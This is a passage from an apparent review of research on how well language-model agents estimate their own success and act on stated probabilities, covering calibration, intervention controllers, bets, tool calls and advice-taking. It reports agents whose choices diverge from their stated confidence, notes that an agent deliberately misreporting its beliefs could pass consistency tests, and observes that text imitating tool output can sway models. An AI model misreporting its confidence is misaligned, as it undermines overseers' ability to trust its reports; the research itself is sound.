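In ALFWorld, the step number was a much better predictor of success. With Qwen3.5-9B, the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. An agent still working at step 40 would therefore probably fail. Llama's stated confidence ranked runs worse than chance, so a controller would have done better to ignore it.

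On HotpotQA, two thirds of the runs with Qwen2.5-32B took exactly three steps, so the step number was less useful for predicting success. Stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than the step number, but the difference could be due to chance. The stated confidence of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, ranked its HotpotQA runs clearly better than the step number did, but its calibration error was 0.248, about twice that of Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions.

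The calibration comparison is a little unfair, because the baseline was fitted to past outcomes and the stated numbers were not. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated the stated numbers in the same way, the difference in calibration disappeared, but in ALFWorld the step counter still ranked runs better. For Llama, recalibration changed nearly every estimate to 0.11, the average success rate over all the steps at which the model gave an estimate. The calibration error fell below 0.001 even though the estimates no longer distinguished between runs.

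Averaging over a whole run also hid that some models started out underconfident and became overconfident. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Gemini and Llama were overconfident from the start and became more so. The longest runs are mostly the ones going badly, and the models did not lower their estimates enough as runs went on.

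Good estimates matter most at these late steps, when a controller has to decide whether to spend more on a struggling run. Applying the same correction rule at every step will not fix the late estimates. A developer can instead fit a separate correction for each stage of the run, or give the correction the step number as an input. However, few recorded runs may reach the later stages, which would leave little data for fitting the correction there.

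### Estimates from the whole trajectory

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, a developer can look for signs of failure in the record of the run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, reduces a finished run to 48 numbers. These describe how the word probabilities changed between steps, how much they varied within a step, what they were at the first and last steps, and how long the run was.

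A logistic regression then turns the 48 numbers into a probability of success. A probe uses the same formula, but its inputs are the network's activations instead of features of the run. One version also drops features that do not help. Zhang, Xiong and Wu chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive to collect. With 100 to 400 runs, it was more accurate than neural networks trained on the same problem, and its results varied less.

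| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, trajectory method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trajectory method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, nearly all the gain was in calibration. The agent rarely succeeded, so giving every question a low probability would also produce a low ECE. Temperature scaling, applied to the word probabilities of the last step, gave an ECE of 0.436 on the same questions, probably because it cannot move a probability across 0.5.

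The trained method worked on similar tasks but not on very different ones. After training on SimpleQA, it had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than a version trained on HotpotQA. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a version trained on GPQA. A version trained on seven datasets together was also tested on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks it had not been trained on. It was better calibrated than a version trained on GAIA, with an ECE of 0.118 compared with 0.142, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.65 compared with 0.69.

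Some providers don't supply word probabilities, but a run can be scored in other ways. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared three kinds of score, none of them trained on outcomes. The first combined the word probabilities of the agent's actions, the second was the model's judgement of its own transcript, and the third measured agreement when the task was run three more times. They used five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, three of which simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

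Agreement between runs can mean that the agents' closing messages are consistent, that their actions overlap, or that a second model judges that they reached the same outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan measured the overlap in actions by dividing the number of action types that two runs shared by the number that appeared in either. If an agent searched, edited and tested in one run but only searched and edited in another, the overlap is 2/3.

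None of these scores worked in every setting. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, a score based on word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns, but 0.23 when only the first turn was used. When models were asked whether their own run had succeeded, AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on general tool use but 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Agreement on outcomes reached 0.87 for one model on the airline tasks. It fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini on the telecoms tasks, where the agent failed 89% of the time and most comparisons were between two failed runs.

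Averaged over models and tasks, the best score of each kind had an AUROC of 0.63 for word probabilities, 0.69 for self-judgement and 0.71 for overlap in actions. These averages are somewhat too high, because Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best version of each kind after seeing the results, which helped the kinds with more versions most. The airline set also had only 50 tasks. Self-judgement is the easiest of the three to use, since it takes one extra query. Measuring overlap in actions requires rerunning the task, which takes several times as much computation and needs a copy of the environment, because actions such as refunds can't be repeated on real customers.

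### Newer models and agents in real use

Newer models seem to be better calibrated, but no better at discrimination. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested 15 models released over about two years on tasks from GAIA and an airline customer service benchmark. It collected the agent's confidence in each task and measured calibration and discrimination (as AUROC) separately.

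The project's results page, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, reports noticeably better calibration in recent leading models. Discrimination followed different trends on the two benchmarks and in some cases got worse. The study's overall predictability score is based on the Brier score, which can improve through better calibration alone, so developers also need to check discrimination, using AUROC.

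Poor discrimination can come from variation between attempts rather than from poor self-assessment. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task several times and found that agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. If an agent solves a task in half of its attempts, nobody can give a better forecast than 0.5 before it starts. This may explain some of the low AUROC values for estimates made in advance. It cannot explain low values for estimates made after the work, because by then the patch either works or does not.

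Some apparent overconfidence may also come from faulty grading. When the Princeton group removed tasks with grading errors, predictability scores improved in almost every case. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the benchmark marks it wrong.

There is little evidence about agents in real use. All of these studies used benchmarks, and Lin and colleagues write that direct measurements of how one step's errors affect later steps in deployed agents are scarce. Anthropic's data on Claude Code show when the agent stopped to ask a question, but do not include a comparison of stated probabilities with results. This comparison is hard outside a benchmark because users seldom run a full set of tests on the finished work, and they may accept a wrong patch or abandon a correct one.

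Real requests may also be vaguer than benchmark tasks, and users can correct the agent halfway through. Either could change both the agent's success rate and its confidence, so a developer would have to check any confidence adjustment fitted on a benchmark against a random sample of finished real tasks.

### Equal risk, unequal benefit from help

An accurate probability of failure is not enough to decide whether the controller should step in, because the decision also depends on how likely the task is to succeed if it does. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, failing is worth 0, and handing over to a stronger model costs 2. Two runs each have a 20% chance of success if the agent continues, so continuing is worth 2 in both. In the first run, the agent is confused and the stronger model would succeed 70% of the time, so handing over is worth 5. In the second, the agent has deleted a file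 that nobody can restore and the stronger model would also succeed only 20% of the time, so handing over is worth 0 and continuing is better.

The difference between these values is the intervention advantage:

advantage = expected utility of stepping in − expected utility of continuing

The advantage of handing over to the stronger model is +3 for the confused agent and −2 for the one that deleted the file, although both runs have an 80% risk of failure. Handing over can also be more useful in a run with a lower risk. If the agent has a 60% chance of success and the stronger model a 95% chance, the advantage is +1.5, which is higher than for the agent that deleted the file.

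Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured these advantages in ALFWorld. They replayed runs up to a chosen point and then tried all three options from there: continuing, handing over to an expert solver, or quitting. They trained controllers to choose between the options using only the information available to the agent system at that point.

A controller that relied on the predicted risk of failure did badly, even though the predictions were fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. When the predicted risk was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. No risk threshold could separate the two kinds of case, because they were mixed together across the whole range. Recalibration could not separate them either, because it leaves the runs in the same order. In a test on a different confidence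 score, recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the controller's choices.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues improved the controller's choices by training its predictor on the value of handing over instead of on failure, while keeping the same inputs and learning method. The average shortfall from the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where quitting is worth 0.

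On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, a controller trained in this way handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%. A controller that relied on the risk of failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The improvement was small on two sets of reasoning questions, so the method is most useful where help can rescue many runs but not all.

Intervening can also ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure from the steps so far. The model reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the prompt.

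On HotpotQA, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. An agent based on GLM-4.7 lost at most 4 points. Whether intervention helps depends on the share of runs that would fail without it, p, the share of those that it rescues, r, and the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins, d:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

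In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. The formula gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points, because there were few successes to ruin. At those rates of rescue and ruin, intervention would do harm if the agent failed less than 82% of the time. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

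Vasudev and colleagues recommend a 50-task trial of this kind before deployment. It can reveal a large loss like the one with MiniMax-M2.1, but it gives only a rough estimate of the threshold. At a success rate of 11%, only five or six of the 50 tasks would have succeeded without intervention, so the estimate of 56% is based on very few cases.

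## Whether models act on the probabilities they state

Developers often use an agent's stated confidence to predict what it will do next. This works only if the agent's statement and its choice reflect the same belief. In the patch example, an agent that gives a patch a 0.6 chance of being correct should hand it over, because submitting is the better choice only above 2/3. If the agent submits anyway, it may not have acted on the 0.6, or it may penalize wrong patches less than the developer does. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from one choice, so they look for patterns across many.

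### Two tests of a stated probability

The first test checks whether an agent's action still carries information about the truth once we know the stated probability. Suppose an agent states 0.6 for each of 100 patches, and 60 of them are correct. It submits 50 patches, of which 45 are correct, and hands over the other 50, of which 15 are correct. Its actions therefore reflect information about correctness that its stated probabilities leave out. Predicting correctness from the 0.6 alone gives a mean squared error of 0.24. Using the action as well lowers the error to 0.15, a reduction of 37.5%.

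Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that this test works without assumptions about how much the agent values each outcome. It applies to any agent that roughly maximises expected utility, even one that chooses partly at random, provided its values depend only on the action and the true state. Evidence can affect such an agent's choice only by changing its belief, so with the belief held fixed, the choice gives no further information about the true state.

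The second test is whether an agent's choices shift in only one direction as its stated probability rises. If it submits more often at 0.7 than at 0.5, it should not submit less often at 0.9 than at 0.7. Yamin, Tang and colleagues showed that if an agent passes both tests, a near-rational agent that held the stated beliefs could have produced the same record. Passing does not prove that the agent holds those beliefs, because an agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

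A stricter version of the second test describes the same bet in several ways. A developer could tell the agent to submit if the probability that the patch is correct is at least 2/3, tell it that a wrong submission is twice as bad as holding back a correct patch, or tell it that submitting wins 1 point if the patch is correct and loses 2 if it is wrong. All three descriptions imply a threshold of 2/3, so an agent that follows its instructions should switch from handing over to submitting at the same probability each time.

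An agent can also fail the first test even if it always acts perfectly on its current estimate. Its estimate may vary slightly each time it looks at a patch. If the researcher takes the probability from one look and the action from another, the action adds information, as a second opinion would.

### Diagnoses that reveal more than the stated risk

Yamin, Tang and colleagues applied both tests to four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. For each problem, a model saw 200 cases, five times each. It gave a probability in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis.

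| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% |

A more sensitive statistical test found that the actions contained information missing from the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and problem. This was still true after recalibration, which cannot separate cases that had the same stated probability.

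Choices clearly moved with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others the evidence was too weak to tell, and only Llama's choices about fever clearly departed from this pattern.

Some of the extra information may come from variation between conversations. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using a belief inferred from all 16 of a model's answers about a case, which averages out much of that variation. For the most capable models, the actions then added very little information. But the inferred belief was partly based on those same actions, which made the check easier to pass.

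### The same bet in different words

Smolin and Wilder also tested the three kinds of wording. For a threshold of 20%, they told the model in one prompt to screen a patient for kidney disease if the probability was at least 20%. In the second, they told it that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person. In the third, they offered it a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 otherwise. They then estimated the belief at which each model was equally likely to choose either option.

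Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values, and its thresholds changed little with the wording. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B was further still. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action under another wording. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is irrational, since a risk-averse agent might treat a bet differently.

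Small models had more trouble in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). Six Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 12 billion parameters judged 200 cases from 20 fields, such as the chance that a student would drop out. Each model gave a probability from the evidence alone and then, in a new conversation that included the costs, gave another probability and a decision. The study used eight wordings of the decision, including insurance, trading and a choice between a certain and an uncertain payment.

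Without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it stated in the same reply, and larger models were barely more consistent. When the models reasoned step by step, the rate of contradictions fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger ones but stayed between 15% and 50% for the others.

The payoffs also changed the stated probabilities, although the evidence was the same. When models answered without reasoning, the probabilities moved by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation between replies. A study that takes the probability and the choice from different conversations can miss this change. Suppose an agent gives a patch a 0.6 chance of being correct, raises that to 0.8 on seeing the payoffs, and then submits it. The agent has acted on its current estimate, but a researcher who recorded only the 0.6 would count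 the submission as a contradiction.

Wording can also affect a model's probabilities without changing its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, on a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result. In one scenario, Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 responses, whether the prompt described the outcomes as gains or losses. But describing them as losses lowered the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 7 or 14 percentage points, depending on which option came first. A controller that applied a threshold to those probabilities could therefore behave differently under the two descriptions.

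### Nine coding contracts

In another experiment from their self-assessment study, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A correct function earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply. If it accepted, it wrote the code and received the result. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

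The models could solve the tasks in half of the contracts. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning, as in their test on single Python tasks. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most from failure, and their profits rose greatly between the first and ninth contracts. GPT-4.1's confidence hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident, with an average stated chance of success above 50% even on the ninth contract.

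The successful models gained mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get better at telling which ones it could complete, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers. For example, suppose a model estimates a 0.95 chance of completing each of half its contracts, and actually can complete 70% of them. It estimates 0.8 for the rest, and can complete 30% of those. If it accepts everything, it breaks even. If it declines the contracts rated 0.8, it earns $0.20 per offer with the same estimates.

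Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions made sense given the models' own estimates. For each level of profit so far, they found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At its threshold p, a rational agent with profit w would be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function u must satisfy:

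p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

A threshold of 0.8 at zero profit implies that losing a dollar is four times as bad as gaining one is good. An agent maximising average profit would have a threshold of 0.5. Every model appeared risk-averse at every level of profit, though most were less so once they had lost more than $2. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' choices were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, but their estimated chances of success were too high.

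The evidence that models choose rationally is weaker than it appears. Barkan and colleagues checked that each fitted utility function rose with profit, as a rational agent's should. But the equation gives a rising function for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, so this check could hardly fail. The accuracy of the thresholds is better evidence, although a threshold of zero would correctly predict 95% of the decisions of a model that accepts 95% of contracts.

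The apparent risk aversion could also have other causes. The prompt told models to decline any contract they were not confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model may have followed that advice, or learned to discount its own estimates. If it completes only half of the contracts it rates at 0.8, an agent that cares only about profit should accept only contracts rated 0.8 or higher. The fitted utility function would look the same whether the model was discounting its estimates or disliked losing money.

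### Bets, searches and penalties

Studies that use the payoffs stated in the prompt, instead of estimating them from the models' choices, have found larger gaps between stated probabilities and actions. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. In a separate conversation, each model saw the market's probability and could bet up to $100 on either side. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

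If a model states a 0.7 probability for an event and the market price implies 0.45, the model should bet on Yes. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. In a warm-up with a fair coin and a mispriced market, every model except Gemma always bet on the right side, so arithmetic was not the main problem.

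The market's probability appeared only in the betting prompt. A sensible forecaster who had said 0.7 would move towards a market probability of 0.45, which would justify a smaller bet on Yes but not a bet on No. However, the prompt also asked the model for a new estimate, and if its first estimate was close to the market's, a small change could reverse the bet. The models' bets were fairly consistent with each other when the prompt specified a different utility function, so the bets may have followed a stable estimate that differed from the one the models had stated earlier.

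Pal and colleagues also gave the models 400 trivia questions and a reliable search tool, which they were to use only when unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low, and would score 1. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and Mistral's was about zero when it stated its confidence in words.

In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models should give way more often on answers they are less sure of. When Pal and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on this test and GPT-4o mini 0.88, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Llama scored 0.04 by that method but 0.59 when they measured confidence by agreement among 100 sampled answers. Llama's apparent inconsistency therefore depended largely on how they measured its confidence.

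The average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, but with just seven models, this estimate is too uncertain to rule out a substantial relationship.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models a simpler choice between answering a question and declining. A model earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost λ points for a wrong one, and got 0 if it declined. It should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

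Ten models were given questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the option to decline and a penalty for wrong answers. They almost never declined, however large the penalty. With penalties of 10 or more, their choices matched their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 would lose 9.1 points on average, even if that confidence is accurate. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

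Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, instead of letting the model decide. Average scores, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero for GPT-5 nano and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who knows the payoffs can therefore gain by having the controller make this decision. But the rule did not correct the models' overconfidence, and every model's score was still negative, so never answering would have been better.

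### Beliefs read from activations

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the open model gpt-oss-20b to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. The model saw the whole grid as text at every step. They collected 3,194 decisions and trained probes on the model's activations to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each state.

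The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under the decoded belief, minus that of the move the agent made. The average gap was 0.467 when the agent was forced to move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The probe used to decode the belief identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning but only 13% after it, possibly because the information was then harder for the probe to read.

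These numbers depend heavily on the inferred values. In states not used to fit them, those values predicted 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the change in the gap may come from the fit.

Their more direct evidence doesn't require inferred values. In three cases, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into it anyway. In another analysis, they tracked which move the agent favoured as it reasoned and asked it about its surroundings at the same time. The favoured move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases any answer about the surroundings switched between right and wrong. The agent usually changed its favoured move without correcting a mistake about where it was.

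### How much a fitted utility function can explain

The studies differ in where the probability came from and in how they decided what the model valued:

| Study | Source of the probability | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Same reply as the choice | Fitted to the choices |
| Yamin, Tang and colleagues | Separate conversation | Any values that fit |
| Smolin and Wilder | Several separate answers | Mostly the prompt, with fitted thresholds |
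| Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues | Same reply as the choice | The prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | Same reply as the choice | The prompt |
| Pal and colleagues | Separate conversation | The prompt, for bets |
| Okcu and colleagues | Activations | Fitted to the choices |

A model's choices can look much more rational if we fit a utility function to them instead of assuming one. Suppose a model accepts $1 contracts only when its stated chance of success is at least 0.8. If we assume it maximises profit, every refusal between 0.5 and 0.8 contradicts its stated probabilities, but a fitted utility function explains these refusals as risk aversion. We could even call the models that answered despite a penalty of 100 rational by supposing that lost points hardly matter to them, but they would still be ignoring the payoffs in the prompt.

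Asking for the probability and the choice in the same reply should also help, because the probability is then in the model's context when it chooses, but this was not enough for the small models or the models that did not abstain. Capability and reasoning helped with the differently worded decisions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent than GPT-4o mini when users challenged its answers. The task may matter as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that models strongly tend to answer questions, whereas the contract prompt presented declining as an ordinary business decision and urged caution.

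*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) proposes using a language model's stated beliefs and the values fitted to its choices to separate losses caused by factual errors from losses caused by wrong values. This requires the fitted values to predict choices that were not used to fit them. Smolin and Wilder tested this by fitting their statistical model to decisions about two subjects in two wordings, then predicting decisions about a third subject in a third wording. The predictions were highly accurate for the most capable language models and much less accurate for the weaker ones.

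Barkan and colleagues used only one pair of payoffs, so their fitted utility functions have not been tested on others. One test would be to raise the penalty for a failed contract from $1 to $3. An agent that cares only about average profit should then raise its threshold for accepting a contract from 0.5 to 0.75, and a risk-averse agent should also become more selective. If a model's threshold did not move, its caution would look more like a fixed habit than a response to the possible loss.

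## How models choose tools, advisers and untried options on their own

In most agents, the language model itself decides whether to search, whose advice to follow and whether to try something new, with no separate controller to compare the options. Unlike the bets and contracts in the experiments above, these choices don't come with stated payoffs, so the model has to estimate them.

### Needing a tool and benefiting from it

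A model needs a tool if it can't do a task well enough alone, and it benefits from the tool if it does better with it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured need and benefit separately in *To Call or Not to Call*. In one case, the open model GPT-OSS-120B didn't need a web search and did worse with one. Asked what it knew about "Sky Blue", it described the colour and got the top score of 1 for factual accuracy. When it had to search the web first, the results were about football clubs, so it wrote about Coventry City and scored 0.58.

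A model can also need a tool that it is unable to use. Llama-3.2-3B solved 17% of a set of multiplication problems on its own and none of them with a calculator. Need only limits how large the benefit can be:

benefit = score with the tool − score without it ≤ 1 − score without it

Wu and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of web-search questions and three sets of arithmetic problems. Each model did every task three times: without the tool, with instructions to use it, and with a free choice of whether to use it. The researchers counted a model as needing the tool if its unaided answer was wrong or, on open-ended questions, scored below 0.9. They measured perceived need by asking the model whether it needed help, without describing the tool, and they took a tool call as a sign that the model expected the tool to help.

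The table shows average scores for describing 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |

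Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was deciding which questions needed a search. The last column is the score from picking the better of two results after both are known, so no real chooser could reach it. If a tool made no difference and each answer had an independent 50% chance of being right, picking in hindsight would still score 0.75.

With a different search engine, searching would have improved 173 of GPT-OSS-120B's 500 answers. The model searched 144 times, and 79 of those searches improved the answer while 65 did not. It didn't search in the other 94 cases where searching would have helped. Its choices were still better than chance, since searching helped in 55% of the cases where it searched and would have helped in 26% of the others.

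The causes differed between models. GPT-OSS-120B's reports of needing help were fairly accurate, and it usually called the tool after making one, so its main error was a wrong probability that the search would help. Llama's calls had little to do with its stated need. It used the calculator on every multiplication problem even though this reduced its score to zero, which looks more like a habit of calling any available tool. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help, so either the report was wrong or it had no good reason to search. If every call is treated as a belief that the tool will help, a model that calls by habit will wrongly appear to expect a benefit each time.

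Wu and colleagues gave models a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions and told them the price of each search. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they generally overspent even when the prompt stated how many searches they had left. When they had to work out that number themselves, none kept its searches under control.

### Why need is easier to read than benefit

Wu and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict need and benefit from the activations of the six open models. Need was easier to predict than benefit in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and search task, but the average difference was modest, with an AUROC of 0.68 for need and 0.63 for benefit. For GPT-OSS-120B on the task in the table, the AUROC was 0.78 for need and 0.69 for benefit.

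Need depends only on the model and the question, and the activations carry information about both. Benefit also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. In the "Sky Blue" case, the activations might show that the model knows about the colour, but not that the search engine will return football clubs. Adding a description of the tool to the prompt didn't help, and the average AUROC for benefit with the description was 0.61. Only a record of past searches, not a description of the search engine, could show which questions it handles badly.

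### How a tool's output changes confidence

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen2.5-3B a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for maths problems. They compared the model without tools, the model prompted to use them, and a version trained to use them by reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

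| Tool and question set | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to search results being noisy, whereas a program gives definite feedback. This is plausible, but the experiment used a different kind of question for each tool, so it can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the question. A confidence of 0.87 in wrong answers is still far too high.

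A model can become more confident in its wrong answers without becoming worse calibrated overall. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 16% without search to 43% for the trained version. If the confidences in the table hold for all of the model's wrong answers, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least 0.59 without search and by at most 0.54 with it, regardless of how confident it was in its correct answers. The model therefore probably became less overconfident on average, even though it was more confident in its remaining mistakes. Those mistakes still matter, because an agent with 0.95 confidence in a wrong answer has little reason to search again.

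### Advice of known accuracy

If an adviser's accuracy is known, Bayes' rule gives the weight its advice should have. Suppose an agent gives a patch a 0.9 chance of being correct, and a reviewer who judges 70% of both correct and wrong patches accurately says it is wrong. The belief should fall to:

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

If the reviewer approved the patch, the belief should rise to 0.95.

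In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then saw a fictional second model's answer, along with that model's accuracy, and chose again. They calculated the first model's confidence from recalibrated token probabilities.

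When the model could not see its own first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. If the agent overreacted to opposing advice about the patch by the same ratio, its belief would fall from 0.9 to 0.63 instead of 0.79. With the payoffs used earlier, it would then hand over the patch even though submitting it is worth 3.8.

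The point at which the model switched to the adviser's answer shows the same overreaction. A Bayesian agent should switch only when its confidence in its own answer is below the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian switches below | The model usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

With two options, an adviser that is right 50% of the time provides no information, yet the model often followed it.

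Seeing its own first answer made the model more stubborn. Its confidence in that answer rose by about 0.21, although the answer gave it no new information, and it changed its mind after opposing advice in 39% of cases instead of 85%. This partly offset its tendency to overreact to opposing advice. After such advice, its confidence was 0.30 too low when the first answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. Agents usually keep their earlier answers in the prompt, so stubbornness may be their more common problem. Both biases are errors in updating. The model's choices followed its confidence closely, since it changed its mind less often when it had been more confident.

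Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of its initial opinion a model keeps. With odds on a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + strength of the advice, with w = 1

Nine open models doing arithmetic gave their initial opinions a weight, w, of between 0.20 and 0.65. If w is 0.4, initial odds of 8 to 1 against a suggested answer count as only 2.3 to 1. Every model gave its initial opinion less weight when the suggestion came from a tool than when it came from a user. The models could judge the source only from the text, so anyone who can write text that looks like tool output could have as much influence as a tool.

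A second experiment is better evidence of a poor decision rule. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles with a proposed solution that broke at least one condition. When asked to check the proposal, with room for working, eleven models rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. When asked to solve the puzzle, all twelve adopted at least 93% of the proposals they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid proposal, although it had rejected them all when checking. Most of the models did no better than chance when they had to check a proposal with a one-word answer, so part of the failure was that they didn't stop to check the proposals while solving the puzzles.

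### Experts, friends and other models

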